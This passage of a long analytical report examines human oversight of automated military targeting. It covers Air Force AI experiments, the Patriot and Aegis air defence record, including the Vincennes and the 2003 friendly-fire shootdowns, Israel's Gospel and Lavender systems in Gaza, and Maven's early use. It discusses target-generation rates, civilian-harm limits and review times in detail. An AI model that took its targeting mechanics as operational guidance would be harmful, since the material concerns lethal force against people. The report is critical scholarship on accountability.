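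Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. If it held under normal conditions, a commander might ask why operators who write a workable plan less than half the time should approve plans from software that is nearly always right. Recognising a bad plan may be much easier than writing a good one, but the Air Force did not report how many of the software's bad plans the operators caught. People also do badly at long searches for rare errors, and only 3% of the software's plans were bad.

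Later experiments have added little evidence about accuracy. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks. A captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, 2026). Some of that improvement may have come from the extra week of practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when Ohlund described "initial trends" to DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). In another sprint that July, researchers measured runs with and without the companies' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gave no results for speed or errors.

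Journalists have tempered some of the enthusiasm in the official releases, and DefenseScoop watched part of the second sprint. But the reporters got their numbers from officers, and no outside group appears to have graded the plans.

### Disagreement, deception and fatigue

The Air Force has collected at least some evidence on how well people review the software's advice. In December 2024, a Canadian major led a team of American, British and Canadian battle managers that used Maven in simulated targeting. The organisers wanted to assess its speed, scale and accuracy, according to Henley's *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain*. The officer in charge said he expected the data to show that automation helped, but the release gives no results.

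In June 2025, the same battle lab had targeting teams make their own choices without relying on Maven, and observers compared those choices with Maven's recommendations (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*). This design is useful because it records what officers would choose without the software's influence. To measure the value of the officers' review, the lab would also need to show them the recommendations and count how many wrong ones they approved. The lab planned an after-action report for commanders, but the public account doesn't include disagreement or override rates.

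Probasco provides some informal evidence that soldiers overrule the software. Operators in the corps disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. This counts against the idea that people always defer to machines. But a drop in accuracy is easier to notice than one wrong nomination from an algorithm that is usually accurate.

Deception could make both the software and its reviewers less accurate. In the first Scarlet Dragon, according to Army Times, the algorithm identified an inflatable tank standing in the open. The strike was counted as a success, but armies also use inflatable tanks as decoys, and in a war the same strike could have wasted a missile. The inflatable tank was a sensible practice target because the corps wanted to test whether it could connect the system to a weapon. The published results do not show how Maven or its operators perform when an enemy is trying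 to fool them.

The exercises also don't test fatigue. Practice simulations in the second DASH lasted 45 minutes, and operators in the third had an hour to solve their problems. Those sessions put people under pressure, but they can't show how an officer would review nominations at the end of a 12-hour shift in the third week of a war. Longer exercises would be expensive, but adding decoys and wrong nominations to the existing ones would cost much less, since researchers already measure each run.

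## The record of air and missile defence

Air defence crews have worked for more than 40 years, including in wars, with weapons that can choose a target and fire unless somebody stops them. Investigators have examined some of the crews' worst mistakes. This record is therefore the best evidence of how people supervise such weapons when they are bored or frightened, and of why militaries gave up approving each shot.

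During the Battle of Britain, headquarters staff filtered and plotted radar reports by hand before fighters went to meet a raid. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the weakening of human control to supersonic aircraft and advanced missiles, which made air defence more complex and left crews less time to react. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies wanted defences that could respond faster. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at close range, entered service in 1980. By 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over 20 states.

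### From radar contact to launch

An engagement begins when a radar detects an object. The system joins successive detections into a track, which records the object's position, height, speed and direction. The software or the crew then has to work out what the object is and whose it is. Its speed and path help show what it is. To establish whose it is, the system sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, displays the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

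If there are several threats, the software ranks them by rules people set in advance. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must then authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

Aegis, the Navy's ship-based system, offers similar choices. In CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) set out the modes side by side:

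| What the machine does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects and leaves identification to the crew | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies each track | Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track settings |
| Picks out threats for the crew to engage | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

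The drop-track setting removes weather and other clutter from the display, much as Maven's first software was supposed to spare analysts from watching empty video.

Bode and Watts found reported times of about six seconds from detection to engagement for several close-in weapon systems in automatic mode, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time. Operators therefore exercise control mostly by deciding when to switch the automatic mode on and off.

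Official assurances of human control are hard to interpret. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a person must authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx gun. He could have meant that a person approves each burst of fire, or only that a person switches the gun to automatic. Iron Dome, which Israel uses against rockets, raises the same doubt. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that operators of such systems, if they have any role, can only accept or override the computer's plan, and must do so within seconds.

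### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

Patriot did not originally fire by itself. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account of the system by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on it in the late 1970s. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fired at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot defends lower and more crowded airspace, where a friendly aircraft is much easier to mistake for a threat.

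Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules could not handle ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode. Patriot had the mode partly because Safeguard's logic already existed and partly because the mode might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

Ballistic missiles changed the Army's practice. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, because such engagements are too complex and short for a person to take part in every step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down, and in his view the Army became complacent. He warned about the risks in a 1992 paper, without success. By 2002, according to CSET, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default,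 although 18 years earlier the Army had told crews to avoid it.

### Two friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew was allowed to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the units to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's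 seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley's account rules this out for the second shootdown, that of the F/A-18, so CSET presumably means the Tornado. If so, the Army shot down the Tornado with human approval and the F/A-18 under human supervision.

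The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war. The public summary of its classified report does not give the time either crew had to decide. It describes a "largely automatic" operating procedure and operators trained to trust the software. The board thought this design was necessary for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were light. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

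A very accurate system can still fire at the wrong things. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that there could have been millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two mistaken engagements would mean an error rate of one in a million. Yet those two made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, because there were so few missiles to shoot at. Patriot also did well at missile defence, the job the Army wanted it for. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

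The crews had too little information rather than too much. The IFF equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and weak data links could leave a battery "very much alone". *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that an Army briefing also listed jammed communications and "atrophied" skills. More data, if reliable, might have saved both aircraft.

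*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military develops software. It describes an earlier accident in which Patriot tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it. The 2003 shootdowns fit this explanation fairly well, since the designers had prepared for a different kind of war from the one the crews fought.

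### Supervising a machine that is usually right

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley believes that people are very poor supervisors of automation. Their attention fades, as it did in the laboratory studies of vigilance. When something happens, they need time to understand the situation before they can intervene sensibly.

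Training is a limited remedy. Supervisors need to understand how the software reaches its conclusions, so more automation can require more training. After 1991, however, the Army used less experienced crews, trained them for less time, and relied too much on rote drills. Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

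His account is stronger because he gave his warning before the accidents. But it probably makes supervision look somewhat worse than it was, because a shootdown leads to an inquiry, while an operator who correctly stops an engagement may leave little record.

The US military gave people more control afterwards. The Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley points out that waiting for approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles, and that the units were lucky not to face any more in that war. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army also taught trainees to question the software's classifications, but tests of new software still produced mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

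### The Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, a crew that did decide for itself had made a far deadlier mistake. On 3 July 1988, during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. A year before that, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had decided not to engage an Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship with two missiles. The Navy had since given captains more freedom to fire.

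The crew took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing. Bode and Watts, who draw on the Pentagon's investigation, trace this error partly to the display. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. The captain did not know about the change, and no senior officer checked the altitude.

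The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. The crew sent warnings during those four minutes, but the pilot was probably not listening to the channels they used. The frigate USS Sides had the same radar data through a link, but its captain held fire because the aircraft did not behave like a fighter.

CSET writes that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, but the Pentagon's investigation, as Bode and Watts quote it, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left this to human judgement. It is safer to say that Aegis's altitude data were right and the crew misread them. The incident is strong evidence that human approval does not prevent terrible mistakes. It does not show that automatic fire would have spared the airliner, because that would have depended on the criteria the crew had set.

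Some researchers treat the Vincennes as a case of "under-trust", in which people ignored correct information from a machine. Bode and Watts doubt this and blame stress, unfamiliar equipment and a confusing display. The Navy seems to have taken the display problem seriously, because a seven-year research project led to design changes. Critics also asked whether even the best crew could handle the "torrent of data" from Aegis in combat. Data volume may therefore have contributed to the mistake, although a human still made the decision.

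### Comparing the Army and the Navy

CSET draws on these cases to compare how the two services use similar technology. In its account, the Army's guidance and rote training favoured the system over the human operator, and Patriot's reputation from 1991 reinforced the habit. The Navy favours the human operator, with several sailors helping to identify a track and able to do so by hand even when the automation is on. Since both services have had disasters, CSET concludes that neither approach is inherently safe, and that an organisation should match its policies to what the technology can do and what its crews understand.

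The comparison is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Ships and Army batteries work in different conditions, and there are far too few shootdowns to compare error rates. The Navy manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. Crews following the manual must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not give the correct IFF response. A sailor who follows that rule provides little more protection than software programmed with it.

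### Whether human control has narrowed

Bode and Watts see these accidents as part of a longer trend. They examined 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, and found that militaries had gradually automated them over several decades. Operators who once controlled an engagement came to supervise it, often with too little time or information to judge the machine's choice. They argue that this has created an unspoken norm that such a small human role is acceptable, and that the norm could undermine UN negotiations on autonomous weapons.

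Watts and Bode make a good case for the technical trend, but the norm is harder to establish. The system-by-system details in their *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) come largely from manufacturers, defence ministries and the press. A response time of six seconds describes what a machine can do in automatic mode, not how often crews use that mode or what their orders allow. Some changes have also gone against the trend. The Air Force took back firing authority in 2003, and an upgrade gave operators of the French Crotale an infrared camera that helps them tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone.

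Even opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about air and missile defence systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, has written that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to remain within meaningful human control because they fire at munitions instead of people, work within tight limits and allow a person to override them. Bode and Watts reply that crews can operate such systems within those limits and still lack the time and understanding to intervene.

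In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics judge autonomous weapons against an imagined soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons without fear or anger. Real soldiers have biases, strong emotions and physical limits, and he expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the laws of war better than people do. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which suggests judging whether a weapon is fit for use instead of supervising each attack.

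The Vincennes incident supports Heller's view of people under stress. The Patriot shootdowns support it less well, because the system itself reported a missile where there was none. They also show how certification could fail. Patriot worked against missiles and would have passed a test against a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. A certificate would have to state the conditions it covers, and someone would have to notice when those conditions no longer held.

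Bode and Watts instead want operators to understand how the system makes its choices, follow the situation around it and be able to question each choice. Taken literally, this seems to rule out automatic fire by a gun that responds in six seconds, even at a missile about to hit a ship.

### Many slow targets at once

Drones can strain air defence crews by arriving in large numbers. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second and a radar first detects it 15 kilometres away. The crew has five minutes, six times as long as for the missile that flies at 300 metres a second, and an officer can study the track with some care. But if 100 such drones arrive together, the same officer has three seconds for each, slightly less than the 3.6 seconds available to an officer who must sign 1,000 nominations an hour. In air defence, however, the enemy sets the pace, and any drone the officer does not get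 to may hit its target.

Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot, but he accepts a high degree of automation against large ballistic missile attacks because operators who supervised each engagement too closely could be overwhelmed. The same reasoning applies to drones, but crews have more alternatives when the targets are slow. They can divide the sky among more officers, approve fire at a whole group of drones with one decision, or limit automatic fire to airspace that friendly aircraft avoid. The last option resembles the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended.

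Faster automation does not guarantee success either. According to media reports that Bode and Watts cite, Pantsir systems in Libya had trouble intercepting small drones, and some of the systems were destroyed.

The automatic modes remain in service. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The group wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because a system's design largely determines how well people can oversee it in service. The US directive has an exemption for saturation attacks, so the Pentagon could probably field more supervised guns to defend bases against drone swarms without the usual senior review.

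The Patriot record is a limited guide to how well crews would supervise such weapons. The crews Hawley studied had to stay alert through long periods when almost nothing happened, whereas a crew under attack by hundreds of drones would have too much to do. It would probably be more alert, but would have even less time to notice a friendly aircraft among the targets.

### Why the machines received authority to fire

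Militaries automated firing mainly because a missile can arrive before a person has finished deciding, and several can arrive together. If eight missiles are 50 seconds away and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve at most five before the missiles hit. The Scud attacks and the loss of the Eilat both led to more automation for similar reasons. The Army's 2002 guidance also cited the very limited time for decisions about ballistic missiles. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that at current missile speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence.

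Data volume explains other parts of the automation. Clutter and large numbers of tracks are good reasons to let software identify objects and simplify the display, but a crew can use those functions and still approve every shot. Heavy air traffic also gives a system more chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. In 2003 this was a reason to restore human approval, and the Air Force did so.

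### What carries over to offensive targeting

Most offensive targeting lacks the short deadline that justifies automatic fire in air defence. If an officer spends another ten minutes assessing a parked rocket launcher, it may drive away, but the same delay with an incoming missile may get the crew killed. A launcher about to fire at troops is closer to the defensive case, but the officer may still have to find out who is in the farmhouse next to it, a check that a ship's crew does not have to make before firing at a missile over the sea.

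Vehicles and people are also harder to identify as targets than missiles are. A ballistic missile's speed and path distinguish it from almost everything else in the sky, yet Patriot reported one that did not exist. A truck carrying rockets may look much like one carrying vegetables. Success against missiles is therefore weak evidence that software could safely choose vehicles or people to attack.

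An officer who oversees usually reliable targeting software has the same difficulty staying alert as a Patriot operator, and may also lose the skill needed to take over. Patriot's history also suggests that an automatic mode intended for emergencies can become routine once it appears to work. Requiring approval for each target is only a partial protection, since a person apparently confirmed the shot at the Tornado. Targeting officers usually have more time than that crew had to look for other evidence, if their commander lets them use that time.

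## Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

Officers who served in Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, have given journalists unusually detailed testimony about approving targets that software had nominated. They said a person still approved every strike. Their testimony is therefore evidence about whether software starts recommending targets and whether human review weakens, but it can't show that a military removed human approval.

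The Israeli military used the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to recommend structures to bomb and Lavender to rate how likely a person was to be a militant.

### Buildings

*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) is a Washington Post investigation of these systems. According to a summary in The Jerusalem Post, the algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's stock of targets ready to attack. A former military leader told The Washington Post that image recognition could find tiny changes in years of satellite footage, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher, and do a week's work in 30 minutes.

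The Gospel also recommends homes as targets. *A mass assassination factory*, published by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described four kinds of target: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" such as high-rises and public buildings. Three of the sources said that strikes on power targets were meant to put civil pressure on Hamas. A former officer said that a person would review each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

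Outsiders know little about how the Gospel generates its recommendations. After the 2021 war in Gaza, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported that the system had data on targets but lacked data on what was not a target, because the military had discarded the material that analysts examined and rejected.

### People

Lavender begins with a list of known militants and learns from surveillance data what they have in common. It then looks for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". The book lists examples of incriminating features, including frequent changes of phone or address and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

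Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and data science that the software probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. With this method, the software learns from people the army has already labelled as militants and from a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. It can rank the second group by resemblance to the first, but because it has no confirmed civilians to learn from, nobody can tell from its ratings alone how many people above a given score are civilians. Officers choose the score above which a person can become a target, and somebody has to check a sample of the people above it to learn how often they are wrongly flagged.

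According to the officers' testimony, several steps precede a strike on a suspected junior militant. An officer checks that the person is a man. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, sends an alert when he enters his family home. Another program estimates how many civilians are inside by reducing the pre-war number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood that has supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood has left, the program counts five people in a house that had ten. If the estimate is within the permitted limit, the air force can bomb the house.

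### Six officers

Most of this account of the Lavender system comes from Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), a second investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

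The number of witnesses varies by claim. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000. Two said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B, said that an approval took about 20 seconds.

B. used Lavender, so he was well placed to know how long his own checks took and what the army required of him, but not necessarily what other officers did. He also saw some merit in the software, telling Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

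The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. Abraham's sources said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the army largely stopped these strikes around the time it stopped requiring a full check. The testimony is therefore not a reliable basis for counting how many people died after a 20-second review.

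### Twenty seconds

The number of nominations reaching B. did not by itself force him to decide in 20 seconds. He said he did "dozens" of these checks a day. If that meant 60, they took him 20 minutes in total at 20 seconds each, and he could have spent eight minutes on each and still finished in an eight-hour shift. He presumably had other duties, though, and checking a man's phone records properly might have taken far longer than eight minutes.

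The army could probably also have briefly reviewed the evidence on all 37,000 people on the list. At ten minutes per person, the review would take about 6,170 hours, or 11 days for 100 analysts who worked eight-hour shifts and were busy 70% of the time. The army's targeting division employed hundreds of officers and soldiers. The army's older procedure for approving the killing of one person was much slower. Officers had to cross-check that he was a senior militant, find his home and contact details, and establish when he was at home. If this took one working day per person, 100 analysts would need 370 days.

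The army could therefore review tens of thousands of people quickly or a few dozen thoroughly. An intelligence officer who defended the reliance on Lavender told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time. By that account, the army decided how carefully to review a target based on his value, with little regard for how certain anyone was that he was a militant.

B. also described the check as almost worthless. He listened for a male voice, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks. This could reveal that a woman was using a militant's phone, but not what he called the most common error, in which the militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Even a ten-minute check would have made little difference if the officer had listened only for a male voice.

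### Ten per cent

The army authorised wide use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. B. took this to mean that one in ten people on the list was not a member of the military wing, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

The true error rate could be quite different. If the staff checked 300 names, chance alone could put it anywhere from about 7% to 13%. The sample also described the list at one threshold, and the officers said the threshold changed. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data had included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers counted such people as affiliated with Hamas, the sample would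 have understated how many of those selected were not fighters.

The 10% also covers only misidentified targets, not the other people in the house. An officer called A. gave the example of one militant at home with ten civilians. In 100 such strikes with a 10% error rate, the army would kill 90 militants, ten misidentified men and 1,000 other residents. A perfect reviewer would cancel ten strikes and save 110 of the 1,010 civilians. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would rule out all 100. In this example, the limit on civilian deaths per strike affects the civilian toll far more than the accuracy of identification does.

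### The military's account

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. Its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. It said most of its munitions were precision-guided and denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

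Much of the IDF's statement is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the IDF described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. An officer who listened for a man's voice might have recorded that as the required independent examination. The accounts conflict over whether there was an exception for junior militants. The officers said the army required no further check of the identification for them, but the IDF said its procedures apply to every target.

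The IDF's denial that AI predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In the 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined, a Unit 8200 commander described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also observes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

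Kahn and colleagues, who compared West Point cadets with civilians, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote, cite only the Washington Post's investigation, and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper.

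The point about confidence levels is persuasive, and B. makes much the same one, saying that the checks became shorter after the army decided that the system was usually right. But this supports the report of very short reviews, since a commander who accepts a 10% error rate has little reason to require long ones. The Post's description of vetting by an analyst and a senior officer is some evidence against B.'s account, but as the Jerusalem Post summarises it, the passage concerns tunnels, rockets and other military targets, whereas the 20-second claim concerned people. The footnote is therefore not enough to dismiss B.'s testimony, although one officer's account can't establish general practice.

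### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the IDF, gave the best-known figures for target production in an interview with the news site Ynet, which The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023. He said that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-assisted targeting division produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

The comparison exaggerates the change. +972 Magazine collected the number of targets that Israel attacked in each war:

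| War in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

At 50 a year, the military would have needed 30 years to prepare the 1,500 targets it attacked in 2012. Kochavi's lower figure must describe quiet years or a particular kind of target, while his higher one describes a war. A lecturer gave NPR a more useful comparison, estimating that 20 intelligence officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He estimated that the Gospel could produce 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is roughly 50 to 120 times that rate.

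The new rate doesn't explain the scale of the bombing in 2023 either. At 100 a day, the division would have produced 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of those attacked. The rest must have been stored before the war, produced at a faster rate, or supplied by other sources such as troops on the ground.

### Data, demand and rules

Three explanations for the increase lead to different predictions:

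| Main cause | Target production should rise when |
|---|---|
| More surveillance data than analysts could examine | Software starts to search material the military already holds, even if nobody has ordered more strikes |
| A demand for more targets than analysts could produce | The target bank runs low or commanders want more strikes |
| A choice of thresholds and permitted civilian harm | The military changes who counts as a target or how many civilians a strike may kill, even if the data stay the same |

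The data explanation fits part of the 2021 increase. One source told +972 Magazine that the Gospel processes data that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers could not process", and software was clearly working through a backlog when it searched years of satellite footage. Before the 2023 war, the official in charge of the target bank said that the military could generate targets faster than it attacked them. One would expect this if target production had been limited by how much data analysts could process.

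Later disclosures show similar pressure from the volume of sensor data. In 2026 Haaretz reported on internal IDF documents about Server in the Sky, software aboard Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets and selects which information to send to people on the ground. The drones' flight hours had increased fivefold after 7 October. One linked system covers up to 80 square kilometres with ten cameras, much as Gorgon Stare did for the US Air Force. Filtering on the aircraft is a natural response to that much video.

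More data did not always reduce the work. The algorithms had trouble with slang in intercepted conversations, and a person familiar with the problem asked the Post, "do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" Unit 8200's commander wrote in his book that more information and more variety were better, because they would let a machine create tens of thousands of targets. He also complained that humans cannot process so much information and that a wartime staff "still cannot produce enough targets per day". The second complaint only makes sense if somebody wanted more targets.

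Evidence of that demand for targets is strong. Intelligence sources said the air force ran out of targets of military value in 2014 after attacking 100 to 200 a day for three weeks, and in 2021 after ten days at the same rate. Israel had created the targeting division in 2019 to produce targets faster, and one member said its staff felt they were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Two people familiar with the operation told the Post, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that in 2023 the Gospel refilled the target bank quickly enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. Another officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

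Company records also loosely fit this explanation. The Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its prewar level, while the data it stored on Microsoft's servers only doubled between then and July 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The military's use of AI therefore probably grew much faster than its stored data. But a small starting figure can make an increase look large, and the military may have used much of this AI for work other than targeting. In 2025 Microsoft opened an inquiry after the Guardian reported that the military had used recordings of Palestinians' phone calls to identify bombing targets. That September, Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to its Azure cloud services. The inquiry concerned surveillance and the company's terms of service, so it could not establish how officers reviewed targets.

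Before October 2023, the Israeli army reserved strikes on people in their homes for senior militants, and the list contained a few dozen names. It then changed its rules to make every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior militants, a potential target of such strikes. Abraham's sources said this change made the list too long to handle by the old procedure, so the army turned to automation.

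The officers also described smaller changes that raised or lowered the number of strikes within days. B. said that on days without targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. After the first week, the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack". The limit later rose again. No change in surveillance data could explain this pattern. General Peter Gersten, a US commander in the war against the Islamic State, said that his forces had typically allowed no civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander. Under that rule, the same Lavender list could have led to far fewer strikes.

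Power targets also fit this explanation. They made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days, and a former intelligence official said anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could find some connection to Hamas. The IDF said all its attacks had legitimate military targets. Either way, analysts can identify a high-rise without sifting through vast amounts of data.

Unexamined data probably explains much of why software could produce targets so quickly in 2021, but it does little to explain why the army wanted so many, attacked junior militants in their homes, or accepted such a short check. Demand for targets and the army's rules explain those decisions much better, if the testimony is broadly accurate.

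### Records that could decide the question

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge these reports without full access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used each tool.

The most useful record would be a log of each nomination, with its score, the threshold in force, the evidence the officer opened, and the time between opening and approval. It would show whether the 20 seconds B. described was common. It would also show whether officers with fewer nominations spent longer on each, which would be expected if overload caused the haste.

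An investigator could separate the three explanations by comparing daily records of incoming data, requests for targets, thresholds and civilian-harm limits. Days when only one of these changed would be especially informative. If approvals doubled on the day the army lowered Lavender's threshold, while the data and the staff stayed the same, data volume could not have caused the increase.

The hand-checked sample would show what the army meant by "affiliated with Hamas" and at which threshold it measured the error rate. Checks made after the strikes would be more useful, but some may not exist. After killing someone, the army used to listen to relatives' phone calls to learn whether it had hit the right person and how many others had died. Abraham's sources said it stopped doing this for junior militants to save time.

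## US targeting with Maven, from Somalia to the Iran war

US officers have said much less in public than Israeli officers about how they review target nominations. But journalists have followed Maven from its first deployments in 2017 to the 2026 war with Iran, when US forces attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven at first marked objects in drone video, and by the Iran war it prepared most of what a commander needs to approve a strike.

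### From marking vehicles to preparing strikes

The US military introduced Maven's software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty monitor Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project. Developers had first trained the models on drone video from Somalia to detect objects such as people and vehicles. Manson reports that the early models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

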